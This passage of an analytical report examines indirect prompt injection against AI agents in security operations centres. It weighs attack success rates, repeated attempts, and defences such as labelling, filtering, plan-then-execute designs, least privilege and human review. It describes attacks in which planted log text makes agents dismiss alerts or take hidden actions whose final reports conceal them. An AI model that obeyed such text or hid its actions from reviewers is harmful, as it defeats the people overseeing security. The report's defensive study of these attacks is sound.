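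Sharing an agent has advantages too, because the vendor can correct a weakness for everyone at once and may see an attack on one customer in time to protect the others. But the vendor also becomes a more valuable target. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, describes intruders who broke into software vendors, stole the vendors' access keys and used them to steal customers' data. If a vendor's agent can suspend accounts at thousands of companies, someone who stole the vendor's keys could suspend those accounts without planting any text for the agent to read.

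### Fewer people see the mistake

Removing human review can make an attack more likely to succeed even if the model doesn't change. Suppose planted text leads an agent to propose a harmful action in 11.8% of attempts, and a reviewer rejects four in five of those proposals. About 2.4% of attempts would then succeed. If the SOC let the agent act without review, 11.8% would succeed, five times as many.

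The four-in-five figure may be optimistic if the reviewer reads only the agent's account of what it did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that tested whether attackers could hide a harmful action from the user. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the action and its final answer gave no sign of it. For example, an agent summarising someone's email could mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of the summary.

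In the competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants knew exactly what action they had to cause and could read the preceding conversation, which a real attacker usually can't. The scenarios covered office tasks, coding and websites, and none tested a SOC product. The organisers work at Gray Swan AI, which runs such competitions, and several co-authors work at companies whose models were tested.

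People could detect many of these attacks by reading the agent's full record of tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues think such records are too long and complex to inspect effectively. In Tenet's Cloudflare demonstration, an analyst who read only the final message would have seen the agent's report that it had resolved the issue.

### What attackers gain

When few SOCs used agents, attackers had little reason to write instructions aimed at them. In Flashpoint's survey, 25% of respondents were using agentic AI. If planted text fooled 11.8% of agents, it would work on about 3% of organisations at that level of adoption and on about 9% if 80% used agents. Writing the text would take the same effort in both cases.

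Dziemian and colleagues' competition offered $40,000 in prizes, or less than $5 for each successful attack. Many participants probably also wanted the challenge or the recognition, so criminals might not work as cheaply. But attackers can reuse an attack that works, and some strategies worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and several families of models. Participants could see what had worked on one model and adapt it for others, which may exaggerate how well attacks transfer, although real attackers can do the same.

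Planted text can also expose the attacker. Most log entries are ambiguous, but text addressed to an AI agent is a fairly clear sign of hostile intent. An intruder who would otherwise blend in with normal activity might prefer to leave it out.

Attackers may already seem to be doing this on a large scale. In a February press release, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that attackers had exploited "legitimate GenAI tools at more than 90 organizations" by injecting malicious prompts. OODA Loop described these as security tools in its headline, *Adversaries hijacked AI security tools at 90+ organizations*.

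The figure matches a passage in CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) on a different subject. In August 2025, an attacker uploaded malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, to a public code library. The malicious code was designed to use victims' own AI command-line tools, such as Claude and Gemini, to write commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the code, but it doesn't report how many of the AI tools followed its instructions.

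These attackers already had a program running on the victim's computer and used it to give the AI tool instructions directly, so they didn't need to plant text in a log and wait for an agent to read it. The incident is good evidence that attackers will use AI tools they find on a victim's machine, but it provides almost no evidence about SOC agents.

CrowdStrike regards attempts to confuse AI triage with hidden text as experimental and not yet consistently effective at scale. OODA Loop notes that new SOC agents can rewrite firewall rules, but says nobody has yet exploited this at scale.

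### Ten attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, fixed answers had the lowest average attack success rate of any defence, but planted text still succeeded 11.8% of the time. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − (1 − 0.118)¹⁰, or about 71.5%.

How much this helps depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker hiding a break-in that sets off ten alerts needs the injected text to work all ten times, and the chance of that would be less than one in a billion. An attacker who wants an agent to open a firewall needs it to work only once. Giving agents authority to act therefore lets attackers benefit from repeated attempts, which they often couldn't do when agents only read alerts. The 11.8% comes from a model without tools, though, so the rate for harmful actions could be higher or lower.

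It's also doubtful that the attempts would be independent. The 11.8% is an average over 12 combinations of text and task, with success rates from 0% to 38%. In five of them, the text never worked in 120 trials, so more attempts would probably fail too. The chance of success in ten attempts changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance of at least one success in ten |
|---|---|
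| Each attempt has an independent 11.8% chance | 71.5% |
| The attacker picks one of the 12 combinations at random and keeps to it | 45% |
| All ten attempts succeed or fail together | 11.8% |
| The attacker keeps to the combination with the 38% success rate | 99% |

The second and fourth rows still assume that attempts within a combination are independent. That is unlikely if the attacker sends the same text each time, so an attacker would do better to send ten different texts than to repeat one ten times. Pandey and Bhujang ran their model at a setting that makes it give nearly the same answer to the same input. Shah used a more random setting, but GPT-4o still resisted one planted command in all five trials and ran another in all five.

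Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, so participants didn't seem to run out of texts that worked. But participants could read the agent's replies and adjust their texts, while someone who plants text in a log usually gets no feedback unless the effect is visible from outside.

Failed attempts also give the SOC a chance to respond. If it notices 20% of them and shuts the attacker out each time, the attacker's chance of success within ten attempts falls from 71.5% to 39%, assuming the attempts are independent. If it notices half, the chance falls to 21%. These figures are optimistic because an attacker who loses one network address can often switch to another.

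Whether the SOC notices planted text depends partly on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it in 80% of Shah's trials, Sonnet 4.6 in 72% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 6%, while Llama never recognised it. An agent that ignores planted text and closes the alert without reporting it resists that attempt but doesn't make the next one harder.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting for a person's approval takes time, and some attacks do their damage quickly. CrowdStrike measures breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to others. For criminal intrusions, the average fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. In a later press release about the first half of 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

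An intrusion Microsoft describes shows why minutes can matter. The attacker's first malicious action with a stolen account exposed the credentials for the targeted company's entire user directory. After that, blocking the account could no longer prevent the attacker from gaining control of the whole network.

CrowdStrike uses its figures to promote automatic response, and its *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire* argues for products that isolate a computer before an automated attack can reach the next one. The argument is strong for the fastest attacks, but the most dramatic figures can make a short delay seem to matter more often than it does.

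For example, CrowdStrike's press release says that data theft began within four minutes in one intrusion at a law firm, but the timeline in the full report shows that a firewall blocked the first attempt. The attacker then turned to Google Drive, where activity continued for more than 80 minutes. CrowdStrike's staff detected the intrusion before the theft was complete. Acting within ten minutes would have been worse than acting within one, but much better than acting after an hour.

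Kutscher reports that in 2025 the median time between one criminal group gaining access and a second group taking over was 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The time fell because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in. The figure measures only the handover, not how long the second group takes to finish its attack.

Many intruders also stay for a long time. The median intrusion that Mandiant investigated went undetected for 14 days, and the median for espionage was 122 days. In these cases, responding faster to an alert would help only if the SOC had an alert and recognised the attack, and even containing a threat in seconds can't make up for an agent having dismissed the first sign of it months earlier.

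A SOC can also save time without removing the person who approves actions. The agent that Koutidis and colleagues tested took between 19 and 58 seconds to turn an alert into a proposed action. If an analyst approved the action within ten minutes, the response would still come well before the average breakout, though too late to stop a theft that takes five minutes. At a small company with no night shift, approval might take hours, so such a company has more to gain from autonomy than a SOC where someone is always watching.

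### The cost of acting wrongly

Containing a suspected attack at once is better than waiting when the expected harm from waiting exceeds the expected harm from containing the wrong thing. If *p* is the chance that the attack is real, *W* the extra damage from waiting if it is, and *C* the harm from a wrong containment, this is true when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *W*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that waiting for approval would add $10,000 to the damage from a real attack. If wrongly locking an employee's account costs $100 in lost work, the agent should lock it whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1%. If wrongly isolating a payment server costs $50,000, the agent should wait for approval unless the chance is above about 83%. An agent could therefore reasonably lock accounts by itself and still need permission to isolate a server.

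However, the formula only accounts for wrong containments that happen by accident. An attacker who can mislead the agent will try to make it confident about a false threat, and will choose the target whose containment would cause the most disruption. A SOC therefore also has to consider the worst action the agent could take, even if the agent would rarely take it by mistake.

Attackers may be able to cause this kind of damage without misleading a language model. Microsoft's Defender, which protects companies' computers and accounts, can respond automatically to attacks, and in 2026 Microsoft added the ability to isolate devices. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a warning from the SANS Institute that attackers might use the tool to disable all of a company's user accounts. According to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev,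 a researcher did this, including to the accounts of network administrators, by simulating signs of an attack that Defender would treat as highly certain.

Microsoft recommends keeping the automatic responses on and adjusting them for different groups of devices. Before a broad release, it tests its detectors without letting them act. It also allows customers to exclude particular accounts and devices, and lets security teams undo every automatic action. Being able to undo an action greatly reduces the harm from a mistake that affects one employee, but it helps less if the administrators who would undo it have lost access to their own accounts.

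Some mistakes can't be undone. Koutidis and colleagues warn that in a factory or power plant, the wrong response could disconnect a sensor or stop a controller, with physical consequences. They tested their system only on ordinary computers and web traffic, so the warning is about possible future uses. A delay of several minutes could also be dangerous in a plant under attack, but reconnecting the controller to the network afterwards wouldn't repair any equipment the agent had damaged.

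## Which defences against injected instructions work, and how well?

A SOC can label or filter text before the model reads it, choose a model trained to ignore planted instructions, limit what the agent may do, and have people check its decisions. In tests on SOC tasks, about 2% to 12% of attacks still succeeded on average against the strongest defences, depending on the study and how it counted success. Limiting what the agent may do can greatly reduce what an attacker gains by fooling the model, but it doesn't make the model harder to fool. Such limits help least when the attacker only wants the agent to close an alert.

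### Labelling untrusted text

The simplest defence marks the parts of the prompt that outsiders may have written and tells the model to treat them as data. Microsoft researchers cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2% with one version, called spotlighting, according to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026). However, an attacker who learns the marking scheme can imitate it. Marking was also much less effective in tests by Pandey and Bhujang, where imitated formatting corrupted 75% of summaries despite tags and a warning.

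Labels probably work better against planted commands than against planted lies, because a model can ignore the commands in a log field and still treat its false claims as true. Detectors that look for instructions also miss text that only makes a false claim. It's unclear how much this matters. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites an experiment in which comments claiming that someone had already audited the code didn't significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. False claims of authority hid 68% of attacks from Pandey and Bhujang's undefended classifier, but the injected text also included instructions on what to answer, so the false claims may not have been the only cause.

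A label also has to stay with the data throughout the investigation. If one agent quotes a browser description in a case note without its label, the next agent may mistake the quotation for the first agent's finding. *AgentLSD* (2026), which tests security agents on deliberately misleading tasks, recommends keeping labels of origin and trust attached as data passes between tools. It also recommends that agents find independent evidence before accepting that a problem is resolved, because an attacker could forge a "resolved" event in a log. Both proposals are sensible, but the paper doesn't test them.

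### Filtering it

A filter removes or blocks suspicious text. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Filters that use machine learning do better than fixed rules on known attacks, but *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) cites research in which they performed significantly worse on new ones.

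In a SOC, the suspicious text may also be the evidence. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares (2026), in *StateFence*, tested this on four tasks, with 64 attacked cases per task for each of four models. For triage, they compared a filter with fixed rules that override the model's severity rating. One rule forces the rating to "critical" if the evidence shows abuse of a privileged account. The table gives the share of cases that a model rated correctly on clean evidence but wrongly after the attack:

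| Model | No defence | Filter alone | Severity rules alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.9% | 29.7% | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 18.8% | 28.1% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 25.0% | 34.4% | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 31.3% | 9.4% | 6.3% |

The filter alone made triage worse. The difference is only four to six cases per model, but it is consistent across all four. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares think the filter removed useful context without stopping the planted text from influencing the rating.

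The paper also gives higher "attack success" rates, such as 53.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 without a defence. These rates count every wrong answer on a poisoned case, even if the model would have got the case wrong without the attack, so the figures in the table better measure the attack's effect.

The filter did even more harm when the task was to list addresses and files linked to the intruder. A broad filter kept only 51% to 75% of them, compared with the 99% that Claude Opus 4.5 found with no defence. A version that collected possible indicators before filtering kept 94% to 98%. Filtering did help with summaries, cutting Claude's failure rate from 23.4% to 6.3%. A SOC that applies one filter to everything its agents read could therefore protect its summaries but make its triage worse.

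The severity rules' results are less convincing than they look because the same researchers wrote both the rules and the test cases. Like playbooks, the rules can't help with an attack the researchers didn't foresee. The researchers also tried attacks written with knowledge of the rules, but on only 12 cases, and the attacker couldn't adjust the text after seeing the model's replies. A test on public security logs with GPT-5.4 is more reassuring. The rate of mistakes caused by the attack was 4.7% for the full system, compared with 12.5% to 17.2% for three publicly available filters.

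### Several layers together

*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests a combination of defences on a larger set of logs. Of the benchmark's 12,847 log entries, 2,569 (a fifth) contain planted text, which stays in storage until an analyst asks a model about the logs. The text is meant to hide malicious activity, cause a false alarm, leak information or take over the model's output.

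Without defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across three commercial models, with a maximum of 88.2%. Attacks that split the planted text across several log entries succeeded 76.4% of the time. Splitting is a serious problem for filters that check one entry at a time, because they see only fragments, while an agent normally reads many related entries together.

The defence combined an input filter, firmer instructions in the prompt and checks on the output. It cut the attack success rate by 90.4%, to 8.4%, which implies a starting rate of about 87.5%. That is closer to the highest result than to the average, so the figures may come from one of the more vulnerable setups. The combined result doesn't show how much each layer contributed.

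A 90% reduction is a big improvement, but an attacker who makes ten independent attempts would still succeed at least once 58% of the time. Karanjai and colleagues conclude that people should keep overseeing security-critical decisions.

Defences that work on log entries may fail when the planted text is elsewhere. *Log-To-Leak* (2026) studied instructions hidden in the descriptions of an agent's tools. With three defences, 55% to 60% of these attacks still succeeded, compared with about 63% against an undefended GPT-4o agent. The defences also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed by two to six percentage points. A SOC that connects its agent to outside tools therefore has to check the tool descriptions as well as its logs.

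### Training the model to resist

Model developers can also train a model to continue its original task when the data contains an instruction. One method, described in *LongPIBench* (2026), is to train it on a mix of clean prompts and prompts containing planted instructions.

The results have improved quickly. In early 2026, persistent attackers got past the defences of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 more than half the time in one of the company's own tests, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder reports much lower rates for the later Claude Opus 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's August results, and Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives those from October:

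| Model | Test of indirect injection | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 scenarios with a browser agent | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own tests | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own tests | 2.87% | Cross |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the companies used different attacks. The comparison within Gray Swan's test is more useful. In that test, the rate fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models in November 2026, so the best current rates may be lower.

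Zero successes in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but a true success rate of around 2% could also produce it by chance. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages measure attempts in test environments, not the chance of a breach in practice. It also reports a rate of only 0.05% for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions. That figure matters little to a SOC, because its attackers can't usually type into the agent's chat window.

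The tests only partly resemble SOC work. OpenAI's indirect tests included text returned by tools, which SOC agents read, along with emails, web pages and files. But a browser agent can usually ignore instructions hidden on a page and still finish its job, whereas a SOC agent has to use hostile text as evidence. Most tests of agents also check whether the model took a forbidden action, but an attacker who wants a SOC agent to dismiss an alert only needs it to misjudge the evidence. A model could refuse injected commands very reliably and still accept a false note that someone approved the activity.

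The companies also chose their own tests. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor works in AI security and benefits if companies worry about these attacks. Bond analysis also isn't SOC work. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a model with a near-zero rate of successful attacks on one test will do as well on others.

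Choosing a model that resists injected instructions is probably still the cheapest improvement a SOC can make, because the models in Shah's debugging test varied from running planted commands 0% of the time to 86%. A customer that buys a finished product should ask which model it uses and whether the vendor can change the model without notice.

### Separating reading from acting

A developer can also write rules into the prompt that tell the model what it must never do. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026), such rules stopped four direct attacks on every model tested but worked inconsistently against an indirect one. These rules are only text in the prompt, and the model may not follow them, so a SOC needs controls outside the model to enforce its limits.

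David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone without authority tricks into using its powers for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that language models are inherently confusable. He therefore wants ordinary software to limit what the system can do, even if an attacker has completely fooled the model.

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, follows this advice. As wal.sh's *Tainted Data in LLM Pipelines* explains, a privileged model writes the plan, and an ordinary program runs it and checks what each piece of data may be used for. The model writes the plan before it sees any untrusted text. For the São Paulo login, the plan might be to fetch the employee's recent sign-ins, look up the network address and write a report. Text in a browser description could make the report wrong,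 but it couldn't add a step that reset another employee's password.

This is difficult to apply to a SOC, where agents are useful largely because they choose each search after reading the last result. An agent whose plan can't change is close to a playbook. A reasonable compromise is to let the model that reads the logs choose its next search from a fixed list, and have a program check that any username or machine it names exists. An attacker could still send the investigation in a useless direction, but couldn't make the agent take a kind of action that isn't on the list.

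The models also have to pass each other fixed fields instead of free text, because otherwise a model without tools can still mislead one that has them. This could happen with Elastic's agent for finding patterns in past cases. Limiting a model to fixed answers cut the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8% in Pandey and Bhujang's tests, but a model that can answer only "benign" or "malicious" can still pick the wrong one.

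Ordinary software should also check any action the agent proposes. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run computer networks, recommends comparing each high-impact change with approved change records, maintenance windows and the list of devices the agent may touch. If a record is missing or doesn't match, the system should do something low-risk, such as fetching more logs or opening a ticket. These checks depend on accurate records, so the agent must not be able to edit the records.

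### One laptop for one hour

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. For example, a SOC might let its agent disconnect an employee's laptop from the network for one hour, but not a domain controller. A domain controller checks everyone's password on a Windows network, so disconnecting it could stop the whole company from logging in.

The agent doesn't hold the password for the EDR software. It sends a request that names a machine and an alert, and a short ordinary program handles the request:

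1. The program looks up the machine in the company's inventory and refuses unless it is an ordinary laptop.
2. It checks that the alert came from that same laptop, using the identifier that the EDR software recorded.
3. If the agent has already isolated five laptops, it sends the request to an analyst instead.
4. Otherwise it isolates the laptop, notifies an analyst and sets a timer to reconnect it after an hour.

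Even if planted text convinces the agent that the domain controller is infected, the program blocks the request to disconnect it. David C recommends looking into failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several attempts. A blocked request to disconnect a domain controller is worth an analyst's time because the agent has either found a very serious attack or been tricked.

The second check follows a rule that David C takes from a discussion between the researcher Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Letting text from a laptop trigger that laptop's isolation gives an intruder very little, because an intruder who controls the laptop can already disconnect it. A literal reading of the rule would make a SOC agent useless for containment, since a stranger who sends a web request has no right to isolate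 anything. An outsider could still email someone a file whose name contains instructions and perhaps get the recipient's laptop isolated.

The limits keep the worst-case cost fairly low. If an hour of an employee's time is worth $100, an attacker could cause about $500 of lost work per hour through the agent. Without the limit of five, the same attack might disconnect every laptop in the company.

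The limits can also help an attacker, who could set off false alarms on five laptops and then attack from a sixth, so the program must pass the sixth request to a person rather than drop it. The timer is a bigger problem at night. If nobody responds within the hour, an infected laptop goes back online with the malware still running. A SOC without a night shift would do better to keep the laptop isolated until morning, which causes little disruption if its owner is asleep.

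None of these checks stops planted text from causing the agent to classify the malware as harmless. The agent would then never request to isolate the laptop, so the program would have nothing to block. The agent's permission to close alerts therefore needs separate limits.

### What human checks cost in time

People can catch some of the attacks that get past other defences by approving actions, checking the evidence for dismissals and sampling closed alerts. These three checks take very different amounts of work. The earlier example of a SOC that uses AIDA and receives 10,000 alerts a day gives a rough idea of the difference. AIDA would pass 127 alerts to analysts and close the other 9,873.

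Requiring an analyst's approval is the cheapest defence. If 20 of the 127 alerts led to a high-impact action and an analyst spent five minutes on each, approval would take less than two hours a day. The delay usually matters more than the labour. The *StateFence* system also blocks high-risk actions unless the model cites at least two separate sources. This check takes no analyst time, but an attacker who can write to two different logs could satisfy it.

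Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite the fields that support any harmless verdict. If analysts spent one minute checking each of the 9,873 daily dismissals, they would need about 165 hours a day, or 21 eight-hour shifts. Software would therefore have to do most of the checking, by confirming that the cited record exists, that it contains the quoted value and that an outsider couldn't have written that value. For the São Paulo login, an entry in the company's list of approved VPNs would count as evidence, but the words "approved test" in a browser description wouldn't.

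Alerts that failed this test would still go to analysts. If only 5% of the dismissals failed and each took 20 minutes to investigate, analysts would again need 165 hours a day. More than 5% may fail, because recognising many alerts as harmless depends on facts that nobody has written down. A SOC could apply the rule only to serious alerts, which fits Pandey and Bhujang's advice to treat a model's output as advisory for high-severity detections.

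Sampling closed alerts at random takes a lot of time for what it finds. Reviewing 500 alerts a day at 20 minutes each would take 167 hours of work a day, and at AIDA's normal miss rate the sample would have less than a 2% chance of containing a missed attack.

A SOC could make better use of the same review hours by choosing which closed alerts to review. For example, it could rerun each investigation without any text written by outsiders, and send a person any alert that the agent dismissed only when it could read that text. At AIDA's price of 11 cents, the reruns would cost about $1,080 a day. This method would need testing and would miss attacks whose only evidence is in the removed text, but it looks directly for the effect of an injection.

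### Is it enough to limit the damage?

The main official guidance is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 1 May 2026 with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. In its announcement, CISA (2026) advises organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also calls for layered defences, strong identity management, oversight and continuous monitoring.

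According to TechInformed, the guidance recommends that organisations start with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks before giving agents more autonomy. Alert triage doesn't meet either condition well, because a SOC's logs contain a lot of sensitive data and a missed attack can do serious damage. A SOC that followed this advice closely would probably start with an agent that gathers evidence for an analyst, and wait much longer before letting it close alerts or contain attacks.

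In an article for the NCSC, David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix, and thinks defences can at best make attacks less likely or less harmful. He advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model. OpenAI has also conceded that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

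Optimists argue that a company doesn't need a perfect model if it can tolerate the worst thing a misled agent can do. *NetInjectBench* supports this view for network agents and argues that checks on each action should be the final safety boundary. David C largely agrees, and his main recommendation is to use ordinary software to limit an agent's actions. The disagreement is over whether a SOC can accept the risk that remains.

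The reply is convincing for actions. If an agent can isolate at most five laptops for an hour, an attacker can cause only minor disruption through it, even if planted text fools it every time.

Restricting an agent's permissions is a much weaker defence against wrongly dismissed alerts than against harmful actions on the network. An agent that can only read logs and close alerts has almost no power over the network. But if it closes the alert for a real break-in, the damage depends on what the intruder can reach, and restricting the agent's other permissions does not reduce it.

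How much a successful injection matters depends on what would have happened to the alert without the agent. Many SOCs leave a large share of their alerts uninvestigated, and for those, a fooled agent is usually no worse than having nobody look. If an analyst would otherwise have read the alert, the agent gives the attacker a new way to hide. To avoid this, a SOC has to have a person read those alerts or require evidence that the attacker couldn't have written.
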